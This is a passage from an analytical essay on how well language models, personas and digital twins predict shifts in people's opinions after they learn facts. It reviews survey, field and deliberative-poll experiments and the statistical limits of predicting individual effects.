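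The models' predicted average effects were wrong by 8.7 to 9.4 points, compared with 4.3 to 4.4 for two simple regressions fitted to human data. A typical target effect for these experiments is 0.15 standard deviations, which is less than 4 points on a scale where people's answers have a standard deviation of 25. The models' errors were more than twice that, so predicting no change might well have been more accurate. Most of the error came from predictions about the action, and those about beliefs and policies were considerably better.

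Li and Ji then edited the treatments to see whether the predictions depended on what the text said. With GPT-4o-mini, reversing the argument of the message about scientific agreement lowered the predicted effect on belief by 4.5 points and on policy support by 3.7, so its predictions about attitudes responded at least roughly to the message's content. Its predictions about the action did not follow the content in the same way. These predictions fell by 1.3 points when Li and Ji reversed the argument, but rose by 3.5 when they only weakened it.

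The models also overstated how closely action follows belief. Among the human participants, the correlation between belief in climate change and taking the action was 0.11. In GPT-4o-mini's simulated answers it was 0.39, and it rose to 0.75 when a prompt asked the model to reason from a psychological theory that links values, beliefs and norms. As the experiments on inequality showed, people can change a belief without changing the preferences that seem to follow from it. In those cases, a model that links the two too closely will predict too large a shift in preferences.

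### Realistic answers and accurate effects

Without experimental results, a researcher can still check whether the personas' answers resemble real people's answers, but this does not test whether the model predicts shifts correctly. In the earlier hypothetical experiment on foreign aid, 60 percent of the control group and 54 percent of the treatment group wanted to cut aid, a difference of 6 points. A model that predicted 58 percent for both groups would be within 4 points of each figure but would miss the effect completely. A model that predicted 45 and 39 percent would be 15 points too low for both groups but would get the effect exactly right.

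Li and Ji found that this happens in practice. Their models' errors about individual people were only 7 percent larger than those of the regressions, but their errors about effects were twice as large. Across countries, realism and accuracy about effects were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.10. Li and Ji also chose the prompt that best reproduced the control group's answers, as someone without experimental results would have to. That prompt, which showed the model examples of answers from similar people, made the predicted effects less accurate in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome, and raised Claude 3 Haiku's error for the action from 8.4 points to 44.2. The prompt based on the psychological theory, which this method did not consistently favour, reduced the error in 8 of the 9 combinations, even though it made action follow belief even more closely.

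Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a particular kind of data, can make its predictions of people's answers more realistic. In 2025, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues introduced SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*. Training a model on individual responses from this dataset made its predictions for studies it had never seen match the distribution of human answers 36 percent better. This is a large gain in realism, but Li and Ji's results show that it need not bring an equal gain in predicting how a fact shifts people's answers.

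*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) reports a newer test that measured effects directly. It introduces Chiron, a model adapted to predict human behaviour, and compares it with three general-purpose models from 2026 (GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) on 15 studies kept out of Chiron's training. Each model answered as 4,277 virtual participants across 45 experimental conditions. Chiron predicted the right direction for 90.5 percent of effects, and the general-purpose models for 78.6 to 83.3 percent. These percentages are consistent with a total of 42 effects, which would mean Chiron got 38 right and the others 33 to 35. With so few effects, chance could explain much of Chiron's lead.

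The general-purpose models did far worse on the size of effects. Their average error ranged from 1.25 to 3.90 in units of Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Chiron's base model, before adaptation, had a smaller error of 0.80. But these figures exaggerate how badly the models predict average shifts, because virtual participants give very similar answers, which makes the standard deviation too small. Suppose a treatment moves people by 0.5 points on a 7-point scale and their answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, so d is 0.33. If a model predicts the same shift but its virtual participants' answers have a standard deviation of 0.2, its d is 2.5, an error of more than 2 even though it predicted the average shift exactly. In one of the studies, each of the three general-purpose models produced groups in which every virtual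 participant gave the same answer, so d has no meaning there.

The direction figures are easier to interpret, and they show no dramatic improvement since GPT-4. *The AI interviewer* summarizes an earlier study in which Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments. GPT-4 reproduced 76 percent of the main effects. The test of the 2026 models followed the same protocol but used different studies and a different measure of success, so the comparison is loose. GPT-4 reproduced only 47 percent of the interactions. Researchers most need models to predict interactions, because detecting them in people takes very large samples. If models predict interactions between facts similarly poorly, their predictions for ten facts together will be less reliable than their predictions for each fact alone.

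### Experiments outside the survey

All these tests rely heavily on what people tell researchers. In a field experiment, researchers vary something in people's ordinary lives, such as whether they receive job training, and observe what they do. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT models on 276 such experiments published in leading economics journals between 2000 and 2024. For each of 1,261 conclusions, a model was given a description of the experiment and chose between the true conclusion, its opposite and a statement that there was no relationship. For example, if the true conclusion was that housing vouchers reduced employment, the other options were that they increased it or made no difference.

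The models chose correctly 78 percent of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. This is somewhat less impressive because economics journals probably publish fewer findings of no relationship than of some effect, so guessing randomly between the other two options might be right nearly half the time. The test also did not cover the size of effects. Chen and colleagues removed any numbers from the conclusions, such as a 30 percent rise in income, because earlier work suggested that models could not yet predict magnitudes well.

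The models answered each question several times, and their answers were surprisingly consistent. For 71 percent of conclusions the models were right almost every time, and for 18 percent they were wrong almost every time. Running a model again and averaging its answers would therefore remove little of its error. A user also could not tell from the consistency of a model's answers to a new question whether they were right or wrong.

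The failures were concentrated in experiments on complex social issues such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. This is unfortunate for the study of idealized preferences, because the harder questions about what people would want on reflection often concern fairness, loyalty and how to treat others.

### Personas at a deliberative poll

Attitudes towards political opponents are another of these harder subjects. In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) tested whether models could predict how such attitudes change, using data from America in One Room, the deliberative poll held in Dallas in 2019. They turned the 526 participants into personas, each with 13 attributes such as age, party, income and state. A model answered survey questions as each persona, then answered them again in a new prompt that began with briefing material. Wali and Tayyab compared the change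 in the model's answers with the change in the real participants' answers.

The researchers ran the tests in December 2025 and January 2026 on five models released between December 2024 and November 2025. GPT-5.1 answered 72 questions and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 20, both for all 526 personas. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 each answered 20 questions for 100 personas. The researchers required the models to reply with a single number and switched off GPT-5.1's reasoning. The results may not hold for newer models or for models that reason about the briefing before answering.

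The most striking results concern five statements about "those people", whom Wali and Tayyab take to be supporters of the opposing party. On a 0-to-10 agreement scale, the real participants' answers moved by −0.21 on average, which the researchers read as a small fall in hostility. The answers from GPT-5.1's personas moved in the opposite direction, by +0.50. Claude's moved by −1.04, Gemini's by −1.36 and Llama's by −1.42, five to seven times as far as the humans' answers. DeepSeek's hardly moved, at +0.02.

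The multiples depend on a flaw in the scoring, which the separate statements reveal.

| Statement about "those people" | Humans | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't know enough | −0.01 | +1.28 | −1.18 |
| They believe untrue things | −0.30 | +0.46 | −2.37 |
| They are not thinking clearly | −1.41 | +0.17 | −3.25 |
| They have good reasons for their views | +1.01 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
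| They look out for their own interests | −0.35 | +0.67 | +0.13 |
| Average, as published | −0.21 | +0.50 | −1.36 |
| Average, with the fourth statement reversed | −0.62 | +0.53 | −1.31 |

The fourth statement is charitable and the others are critical, but the published average combines them without reversing any scores. People's increased agreement with the fourth therefore cancels much of their decreased agreement with the others. Reversing the sign of the fourth statement, so that a negative number always means less hostility, triples the human shift to −0.62. Gemini's overshoot then falls from 6.5 to about 2.1 times the human shift. If Claude's and Llama's answers to the fourth statement moved as little as Gemini's did, their overshoots would fall to roughly 1.7 and 2.3 times. These multiples are close to the overshoot that Ashokkumar and colleagues found in GPT-4. GPT-5.1 still predicts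 a shift in the wrong direction.

Some of the models' movement must have come from the presence of a long text in the prompt, whatever its content. When Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefing with encyclopedia articles on pasta, gardening and chess, which contain no information about political opponents, the personas of both GPT-5.1 and Gemini still moved by −0.75. Subtracting this shift, as an experimenter would subtract the change in a control group, leaves −0.61 for Gemini and +1.25 for GPT-5.1. A comparison of a persona's answers with and without a fact therefore also needs a condition with an irrelevant text of the same length.

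Small changes in wording also affected the shifts. Another test left out independents and used statements that named the opposing party instead of referring to "those people". Gemini's shift was then only −0.34, and GPT-5.1's was +0.24. When the statements named the persona's own party, GPT-5.1's personas became less critical of it by 1.09, and Gemini's became more critical by 0.42.

Wali and Tayyab suggest that the models fall back on stereotypes of partisans instead of reasoning from the briefing, which they call "self-sycophancy". They say that GPT-5.1 stereotypes partisans as hostile to their opponents, while Gemini stereotypes them as favouring their own side. GPT-5.1's results fit this account fairly well, but Gemini's personas became more critical of their own party, which they should not have done if they favoured it. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell what process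 produced the models' answers, because those answers are their only evidence.

GPT-5.1 moved in the opposite direction from humans on 12 of the 47 policy questions. Its average shift across all 47 differed from the human average by 0.04 points, but this is weak evidence of accuracy on any single question, since errors of +2 on one question and −2 on another would average to zero.

A larger problem with all these comparisons is that the personas received only the briefing, while the real participants also spent a long weekend talking with people from the other party and questioning experts. Meeting opponents could itself make people less hostile to them, so the briefing may have contributed little to the human shift. In earlier deliberative polls, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. If the same is true here, the correct prediction for people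 who only read the briefing would be close to zero. DeepSeek's +0.02, which Wali and Tayyab count as a failure, would then be nearly perfect, and the three models that overshot would have done so by even more. GPT-5.1 would be wrong unless merely reading about policy makes people more hostile, which is possible but untested with these materials.

Wali and Tayyab recognize the mismatch and tried to lessen it by adding remarks from other simulated participants to the prompt. This reduced GPT-5.1's shift from +0.50 to +0.17, which was still in the wrong direction, and nearly tripled Gemini's overshoot. This version does not settle the matter either, because a few written remarks are a poor substitute for a weekend of conversation. A group of real people who only read the briefing would provide a much better comparison.

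Wali and Tayyab recommend that anyone who wants to use personas to predict changes of opinion first run a small deliberative poll on the same subject. They advise rejecting a model that moves the wrong way on identity questions and scaling down the predictions of one that overshoots. The scoring of the five statements shows how much the result depends on getting that first comparison right. Dividing Gemini's corrected shift of −1.31 by the published multiple of 6.5 gives a predicted change of −0.20, a third of the change that the participants in Dallas showed.

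## Predicting how one particular person would shift

The tests of language models described so far compare average shifts, but full-information theories are about individuals. Railton identified Lonnie's good with what Lonnie-Plus would want for Lonnie, not with what an average well-informed traveller would want. A voter who hears that the aid figure raises support by 1 point on average still doesn't know how it would change her own support. In the table of six voters, the average shift was +1, but individual shifts ranged from −2 to +3. A model that used the correct average to predict voter F's shift of −2 would have been wrong by 3 points.

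### What averages reveal about individuals

An experiment reveals only one of a voter's two possible answers, the one she gives with the fact or the one she gives without it. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) calls these answers "potential outcomes", the standard term. If she reads the figure and supports the present aid budget, she might have opposed it without the figure, or she might have supported it anyway, in which case the figure had no effect on her.

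Group averages narrow down how a particular person might shift, but less than one might expect. Suppose 50 percent of the control group and 55 percent of the treatment group support the aid budget, in a sample so large that chance hardly matters. The table shows two very different populations that would produce these figures.

| Type of person | Fewest people affected | Most people affected |
|---|---|---|
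| Supports aid with or without the fact | 50% | 5% |
| Won over by the fact | 5% | 50% |
| Lost because of the fact | 0% | 45% |
| Opposes aid with or without the fact | 45% | 0% |

In the first population, the fact changes the minds of one person in twenty. In the second, it changes the minds of nineteen people in twenty, and nearly half of those turn against aid. If p₀ is the share who support aid without the fact and p₁ the share who support it with the fact, then

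max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ share won over ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ share lost ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

A larger experiment would measure p₀ and p₁ more precisely, but it would not narrow these ranges.

Knowing more about the participants can narrow the bounds. *What's the Harm?* (2022) applies bounds of this kind separately to people who share the same characteristics and then combines the results. Suppose half of the voters in the example are Democrats, half are Republicans, and the voters in each party respond as follows.

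| Party | Support without the fact | Support with the fact | Won over | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 80% | 95% | 15–20% | 0–5% |
| Republicans | 20% | 15% | 0–15% | 5–20% |
| Everyone | 50% | 55% | 7.5–17.5% | 2.5–12.5% |

The fact must now have turned at least 2.5 percent of voters against aid, which the overall figures could not reveal. However, *What's the Harm?* also proves that if each group gets whichever treatment produces the higher average support in that group, the data can never show that this choice left anyone less supportive than the other treatment would have.

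### Asking the same person more than once

A researcher can ask each voter for her view, give her the fact and ask again. But moods, misread questions and the wish to seem consistent also affect how much her answer changes.

A control group that answers twice without reading the fact shows how much answers change anyway. Suppose that, on the 0-to-10 scale, the changes in the control group average zero and have a standard deviation of 2 points. In the treatment group they average 0.5 and have a standard deviation of 2.2. If the fact's effect on a person is unrelated to the change that would have happened anyway, their variances add, so the individual effects have a standard deviation of √(2.2² − 2²), or about 0.92 points. If reading the fact also makes people answer more carefully, this calculation underestimates how much the effects vary.

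The researcher now knows that the fact affects people differently but still knows little about its effect on any one person. Real differences in the effect account for only 17 percent (0.84/4.84) of the variance in the treatment group's measured changes. If a voter's answer rose by 4 points, the best estimate of the fact's effect on her is 0.5 + 0.17 × (4 − 0.5), or about 1.1 points, assuming the effects and the noise both follow bell curves. Because of the noise, even a perfect forecast of each person's effect would correlate with the measured changes at only √0.17, or about 0.42.

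Doctors can sometimes learn how a drug affects one patient with a chronic illness by switching her back and forth between the drug and a placebo. A voter can't unlearn a fact, so a researcher would need a new fact each time. The researcher might ask one voter about sixteen policies, pick eight at random, and give her a fact about each of those. With the same noise as before, the standard error of the difference in average change between the two sets of policies would be 2 × √(1/8 + 1/8), or 1 point, which is still larger than the typical difference between people. The result would also only show how easily facts move this voter on average, and she might be stubborn about prisons but open-minded about aid. The researcher would also have to assume that a fact about one policy didn't affect her views on the others.

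### Differences between groups

Researchers can use experiments to check predictions about groups more easily than predictions about one person, because they can estimate the average effect separately for women and for men. In a 2024 preprint, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could predict how effects differed between groups in their 70 experiments. GPT-4 did far worse at this than at predicting overall effects.

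| Difference in effect by | Correlation with the real difference | After correction for noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | −0.01 | 0.17 |
| Ethnicity | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Party | −0.03 | 0.41 |

GPT-4 had little to predict, because the treatments seldom affected the groups very differently. The experiments averaged about 1,500 participants. In an experiment of that size with two conditions and two equal groups, the standard error of the difference in effect is 4/√1,500, or 0.10 standard deviations. If the true differences vary across experiments with a standard deviation only half that large, even a perfect forecaster's predictions would correlate at only about 0.44 with the measured differences. The correction for noise is meant to allow for this, but it turns two negative correlations positive, which simple rescaling could not do. The corrected figures therefore depend on the statistical model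 behind the correction, and they do not settle whether GPT-4 has some skill at predicting group differences or almost none.

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), a randomized debate experiment, also found few real differences between participants. It tested whether gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment or political affiliation predicted who moved towards an opponent's view, and only political affiliation did. Republicans had 60 percent higher odds than Democrats of agreeing more with their opponents afterwards, but this estimate was very uncertain, ranging from 6 to 141 percent. With six characteristics tested, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong (p = 0.02) about 11 percent of the time.

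People in the same demographic group may respond very differently. A voter's prior belief probably predicts her shift better than her age or sex does. Suppose voters move their estimates of aid halfway to the true figure of 1 percent, and each percentage point of decrease raises their support for aid by 0.1 points. A voter who had guessed 25 percent would shift by 1.2 points and one who had guessed 3 percent by 0.1, even if both were 54-year-old Republicans from Ohio.

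Models also misjudge how groups differ before anyone has read anything. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, a Pew Research Center report, Aaron Smith and colleagues (2026) tested synthetic surveys that replaced respondents with digital twins, each a language model given extensive data about one real person and instructed to answer as that person. The synthetic surveys estimated public opinion poorly, and errors were especially common for Republicans and Black adults. The chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* reports that the simulated respondents also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

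An exaggerated starting point can distort a predicted shift. If 98 percent of the simulated Democrats already support aid, no fact can raise that share by more than 2 percentage points, even one that would raise real Democrats' support from 70 to 80 percent.

Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models with ten American and Canadian surveys. The models exaggerated group differences on some topics and understated them on others, so shrinking every predicted difference would not reliably correct the errors. They rarely identified the groups that differed most, and giving every group the survey's average answer was more accurate than using the models' answers for specific groups. The models also did worse for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

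### Digital twins

A demographic persona leaves out most of what makes a person's views her own, and digital twins are meant to supply it. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions on topics including personality, reasoning and economic preferences. Each person spent almost two and a half hours answering them. In 19 new studies, 1,784 of these people and their twins answered the same questions, covering 164 outcomes such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation.

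Peng and colleagues scored the twins on accuracy and correlation. Accuracy is 1 minus the average error as a fraction of the scale's range, so an answer that is off by one point on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833. Correlation measures, for each outcome, whether people who gave higher answers had twins that also gave higher answers.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
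| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The extra answers raised accuracy by only 0.002 over demographics alone, which chance could easily explain. They also raised the correlation, though it remained low. Peng and colleagues give an example of how correlation can improve when accuracy doesn't. Suppose two people with similar demographics would answer 2 and 4. Demographic personas might predict 3 for both, and full twins might predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but the full twins put the two people in the right order.

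The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were closer to the answers the model gave with no information about the person than to that person's own answers. Correlations were lower for political questions and for questions where one answer was more socially acceptable than the others. Many questions about idealized preferences are of both kinds. The researchers also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but no version had a correlation above 0.232. Stronger models released since then may do better.

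Giving models a person's own writing has not solved the problem either. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four models people's Facebook posts and asked the models to answer a personality questionnaire as those people. The posts did not consistently make the answers more accurate, and adding more posts did not systematically help. For people with very high or very low scores, the models often gave answers near the middle. An adviser with this fault would do worst for people with unusual values, whose informed preferences are also the hardest to guess from an average.

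### Why an earlier study reported much better twins

Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and gave a model the transcripts. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* reports that the resulting twins reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion, 85 percent as accurately as people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Differences in scoring explain much of the apparent conflict with Peng and colleagues.

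The 85 percent is the share of a person's answers that the twin matches, divided by the share that people repeat themselves after two weeks, so a twin that matches 68 percent scores 85 percent if people repeat 80 percent. Forecasts can score high on this ratio without using any information about the person. In an earlier test of the twins that Peng and colleagues used, 72 percent accuracy counted as 88 percent of people's own consistency, so that consistency must have been about 82 percent. If people were equally consistent on the questions in the 19 new studies, random answers would score 77 percent by this method, and a model given no information about the person would score 90 percent.

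Park and colleagues also calculated their correlations across all the questions that one person answered, whereas Peng and colleagues calculated theirs across different people's answers to the same question. Suppose one person rates three policies 9, 5 and 1, and another rates them 8, 6 and 2. A model that predicts 8.5, 5.5 and 1.5 for both people can't distinguish between them, but its predictions have a correlation above 0.99 with each person's ratings because it has learned which policies are popular.

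Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, calculated both kinds of correlation on the dataset that Peng and colleagues used for their twins. Correlations across one person's answers were medium to large, but those across people were mostly below 0.30 and no better than chance on about half of the tasks.

Some of Park and colleagues' questions may also have been in the model's training data, which Peng and colleagues point out may include well-known surveys and experiments. They also note that outsiders can't check how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions, because the data are not public. In their own studies, twins strongly favoured the default option in a classic experiment, as people do, but not in a newly designed one.

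Interviews could still be a better source than questionnaires, since someone who explains why she opposes foreign aid reveals more about her reasons than a personality score does. Researchers at the survey platform Prolific compared simulated respondents with a survey of 996 Americans, giving the simulations anything from no personal information to demographics plus interview transcripts. According to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*, they concluded that simulation suits exploratory research but can't replace measurement. Prolific makes its money by recruiting human participants, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The relevance of the information probably matters more than its quantity. When Zhang and Ma predicted personality scores, a small set of closely related answers worked nearly as well as all the data they had.

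### Predicting a change rather than an answer

A twin can predict a person's answers very well even if it can't predict how information would change them. Suppose people's support for aid has a standard deviation of 2.5 points before they read the fact. Suppose also that the fact's effects have a standard deviation of 0.92, as in the earlier example, and are unrelated to people's initial support. A twin that repeated each person's old answer would predict no change for anyone, but its predictions would still correlate with the new answers at 0.94.

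Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, directly compared changes in models' ratings with changes in people's. They used an experiment in which 341 people rated how much they believed statements about immigration or about oil and fuel, saw other participants' ratings, and could then revise their own. Twelve models were given each person's demographics and personality scores and went through the same steps. The models' initial ratings correlated with people's at 0.31 at best, and their changes correlated weakly with people's changes.

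The models generally changed their ratings more than people did, and they were more conformist. Among people, the correlation between how far they were from the others and how far they moved was about 0.32. It was higher in 11 of the 12 models, and often around 0.5.

The study is only partial evidence about how people respond to facts, because its participants were reacting to other people's opinions, which may be a poor reason to change one's mind. The personas had little detail, and the researchers used only models they could run on their own machines, which were not the most capable available. People's changes were presumably noisy too, so even a perfect forecast might have correlated only modestly with them. But more detailed personas would not necessarily help, since Peng and colleagues' much richer ones added little even when predicting people's present answers.

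Predicting a change also requires a model to imitate ignorance, which models do badly. Peng and colleagues found that on questions with correct answers, twins tended to show perfect knowledge where people made mistakes. Zhang and Ma gave models a test in which people see an arbitrary number and then guess how many African countries there are. People's guesses usually shift towards the number they saw, but three of the models gave the correct answer, 54, in at least 93 percent of cases. If a voter's twin answers as if the voter already knew that aid takes about 1 percent of the budget, P̂0 is already an informed person's answer, and the predicted shift, P̂1 − P̂0, will be close to zero even if P̂1 is exactly right. A researcher can reduce this risk by stating the voter's mistaken belief in the persona, which is another reason to measure prior beliefs.

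Adding the fact to the prompt can also change what the model infers about the person. Zhang and Ma explain that giving someone's age as 65 may lead a model to infer that she is retired, in worse health or on a lower income. Similarly, adding that a voter has just read an official budget figure might lead it to infer that she follows politics closely. The comparison would then be between an uninformed voter and a different kind of voter who is informed, much as it was in the regressions on political knowledge.

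### The person's own guess

An adviser's forecast of one person's shift might be useful even if it is poor, as long as it is better than her own. People may well be bad at predicting how their own preferences will change. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson asked more than 19,000 people either how much their personalities, values and preferences had changed over the past decade or how much they expected them to change over the next. Young, middle-aged and older people all reported a lot of past change but expected relatively little in future. However, some may have exaggerated their past change, and living through ten years is very different from reading a budget figure.

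A survey could directly compare voters' forecasts of their own preferences with a model's. Before giving voters the aid figure, a researcher could ask each of them what they would want if the true share were 1, 10 or 25 percent. Asking about several figures would avoid revealing which one is correct. The researcher would then tell a random half the true figure and compare their new answers with both sets of forecasts. Asking the control group again without the figure would show how much of the change came from thinking about the question.

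Suppose most people would guess that a fact won't change their minds. In the earlier example, the effects average 0.5 points with a standard deviation of 0.92. Suppose also that a model predicts this average correctly and that its forecasts correlate with individual effects at 0.2. That correlation may be too high, since it is roughly what Peng and colleagues' twins achieved when predicting present answers.

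| Forecast for each person | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| No change | 1.09 |
| The average effect | 0.84 |
| An individual forecast, scaled down to suit its low correlation | 0.81 |
| An individual forecast that varies as much as the real effects | 1.34 |

The noisy individual forecast can therefore beat a forecast of no change, but nearly all of its advantage comes from knowing the average effect. Without the scaling, it does worse than a forecast of no change. Predicting a shift of 2 points for one voter and −1 point for another may seem more perceptive than predicting half a point for both, but may be less accurate.

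When only one fact is involved, telling the voter the figure and asking her what she now wants is better than using either forecast. An adviser needs a prediction only when it can't do that, for example because there are thousands of relevant facts or because she would need years to think them through.

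## Does success on the tested step support the untested ones?

An adviser therefore needs predictions most where nobody can check them. Someone who wanted to rely on a model in such cases might argue as follows:

1. The model predicts well how people's preferences shift after one improvement, such as learning a fact.
2. It does so by tracking how people respond to reasons and evidence.
3. Deeper idealization is more of the same process.
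4. So the model's predictions about deeper idealization deserve trust.

Even if the first three claims were true, the conclusion would be plausible but not certain, because small errors could add up over a long simulation. Each of the three claims is also doubtful.

### How well models predict the first step

Models rank effects much better than they predict effect sizes, and recent work has not changed that. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports simulations of an experiment in which people read news-style items about crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus. On average, an item moved real people's views on its topic by 0.10 standard deviations. When the model Qwen answered as demographic personas, the pattern of effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the human pattern, but the average effect was 0.64 standard deviations.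 The paper's method of building personas reduced this to between 0.39 and 0.48, still about four to five times the human average.

The size of the error also depends on the model. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) tested several models on the same survey experiment about how accurate people judge information to be. The models reproduced the direction of several effects, but differed in the size of the effects and in what strengthened or weakened them. Without human results, a researcher would not know which model's results to trust.

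Simulations can also produce significant effects where experiments on people did not. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) notes that when Cui and colleagues used models to repeat psychology experiments, up to 83 percent of the effects that were not significant in people were significant in the simulations. One likely reason is that simulated respondents answer too much alike, which can make even a small difference between two groups look significant.

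Models therefore predict the direction and rank of one-step shifts well, but they predict size well only after someone rescales their predictions using human results.

### Success without tracking reasons

A model might do well because its training data contained the results of the experiment or of many similar ones. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies that compared models with people. Only one of those studies, the preprint by Hewitt and colleagues on 70 survey experiments, tested models on scenarios that were new to the models.

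Economic forecasting shows why it matters to test on new cases. Alam, Boyle and Sekhposyan (2026), in *ChatMacro*, found that ChatGPT's inflation forecasts were about as good as standard ones when it was prompted to forecast as if from a past date, but its forecasts of inflation that had not yet happened were largely inaccurate and out of date.

Other models have shown skill at predicting new events. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), a study of prediction markets, all four Claude models beat a forecast based only on how often such events happen, even for events after their training data ended. One Qwen model equalled that forecast and a smaller one did worse. For five of the six models, prominent events were relatively easy to predict when the training data could have included the outcome, and relatively hard when it could not. Foreign aid's share of the budget is among the best-known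 examples in research on political knowledge, so it would be a poor choice for testing whether a model can do more than recall its training data.

Researchers can also check whether a model is recalling the results of old experiments instead of predicting them. *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2026) describes a method for estimating the likelihood that each prompt appeared in a model's training data. If accuracy rises with that likelihood, the model is probably recalling answers.

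Unfinished experiments are a cleaner test. In *Frontiers in Making up People*, Ben Recht (2026) reports Eva Vivalt's finding that models predicted the results of preregistered economics trials published in 2026 with surprising accuracy. The Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament*, which opens in December 2026, will score forecasts of randomized trials with unpublished results. Entrants receive each trial's plan and must submit their forecasts by March 2027, and the organizers will remove any trial whose results come out before then.

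However, even an unfinished experiment may resemble hundreds of finished ones, so a model could predict its result from what such treatments usually do, without using the fact that participants read. It could also predict a small shift every time and seldom be far wrong. To rule out these shortcuts, a researcher has to choose cases where their predictions differ from those of a model that responds to the content.

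| Test | Prediction from typical results for the topic | Prediction of a small shift every time | Prediction from the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that an invented country spends 1 percent of its budget on aid, or 40 percent | The same shift for both figures | The same small shift for both | Different shifts |
| Give a fact that the person already knows | The usual shift | A small shift | Almost none |
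| Give a true but irrelevant fact, such as the aid ministry's address | The usual shift | A small shift | Almost none |
| Give a fact about who pays a tax, when most people are badly wrong about it | The usual shift for facts about taxes | A small shift | A large shift |

Invented topics are useful because their results cannot be in any model's training data, and because a researcher can vary the figures without lying to anyone about the real world. But people may care less about an invented country than about their own, so these topics can show whether a model responds to content, but not how far a real fact would move a voter. GPT-4o-mini passed a similar test, Li and Ji's reversed climate message, more convincingly for attitudes than for action.

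Real people have to take each of these tests too, because they sometimes react to things that are not reasons, such as the mansion on the estate tax slide. A model that predicted this reaction would be accurate about people. But if deeper idealization is supposed to continue the same process, only the part of the shift that comes from reasons should continue. Accurately predicting the total shift doesn't show that a model can separate that part from the rest.

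### Changing the person instead of her beliefs

A model can also produce a shift by simulating a different person after the treatment. Zhang and Ma had noticed that models infer unstated traits from a prompt. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) works out how this affects a simulated experiment.

In a real experiment, the voter's traits are fixed before she reads the fact. A persona specifies only a few traits, and the model fills in the rest from everything in the prompt, including the fact. Let L be the traits in the persona, X the full set of traits, A the treatment and Y the answer. The model's average answer under treatment a is then

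E[Y | A = a, L] = ∫ E[Y | A = a, X, L] × P(X | A = a, L) dX

In a randomized experiment, the last term would be P(X | L), the same for both treatments. In the simulation, it can depend on a, because in the model's training text, people who read budget figures differ from people who don't.

Suppose average support for aid is 6 out of 10 among voters who follow politics closely and 4 among other voters, and reading the figure raises support by 0.5 in both groups. Without the figure in the prompt, the model treats 30 percent of its personas as close followers of politics, and their overall average support is 4.6. With the figure, it treats 60 percent of them that way, and the average is 5.7. The simulated effect is 1.1 points, of which 0.5 comes from reading the figure and 0.6 from the larger share of personas treated as close followers.

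Lin and colleagues propose to detect this "user drift" with questions whose answers the treatment could not change, such as a person's race. Here the researcher could ask each persona whether she voted in the last local election. If 30 percent say yes without the figure and 60 percent say yes with it, the people have changed. Lin and colleagues measure drift by adding up the absolute differences in the share giving each answer and halving the total, which gives 0.3 in this example. Even without drift, chance would produce a value slightly above zero.

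Their remedy is to ask the persona about a missing trait under both conditions, pick one of the two answers at random, and add it to both prompts. This substantially reduced the bias when the trait was relevant to the treatment and the outcome. Adding less relevant traits helped inconsistently and sometimes made the bias worse.

Drift is likely to be a bigger problem for deeper idealization. Few people spend a year studying foreign aid, and those who do were probably unusual to begin with. A model prompted to answer as a voter "after a year of careful study" may therefore describe the kind of person who chooses to study aid, rather than predict what this voter would think if she studied it.

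### Two models with the same first step

Even if a model responds to content and keeps the person fixed, its success with single facts doesn't determine what it will predict for several facts together. Suppose two models both correctly predict that each of ten facts about aid would, on its own, raise support by 2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The first model adds 2 points for every fact, so it predicts a shift of 2n points after n facts. The second halves each further shift, adding 2, then 1, then 0.5, so it predicts a shift of 4 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) points.

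| Facts learned | Adding model | Halving model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
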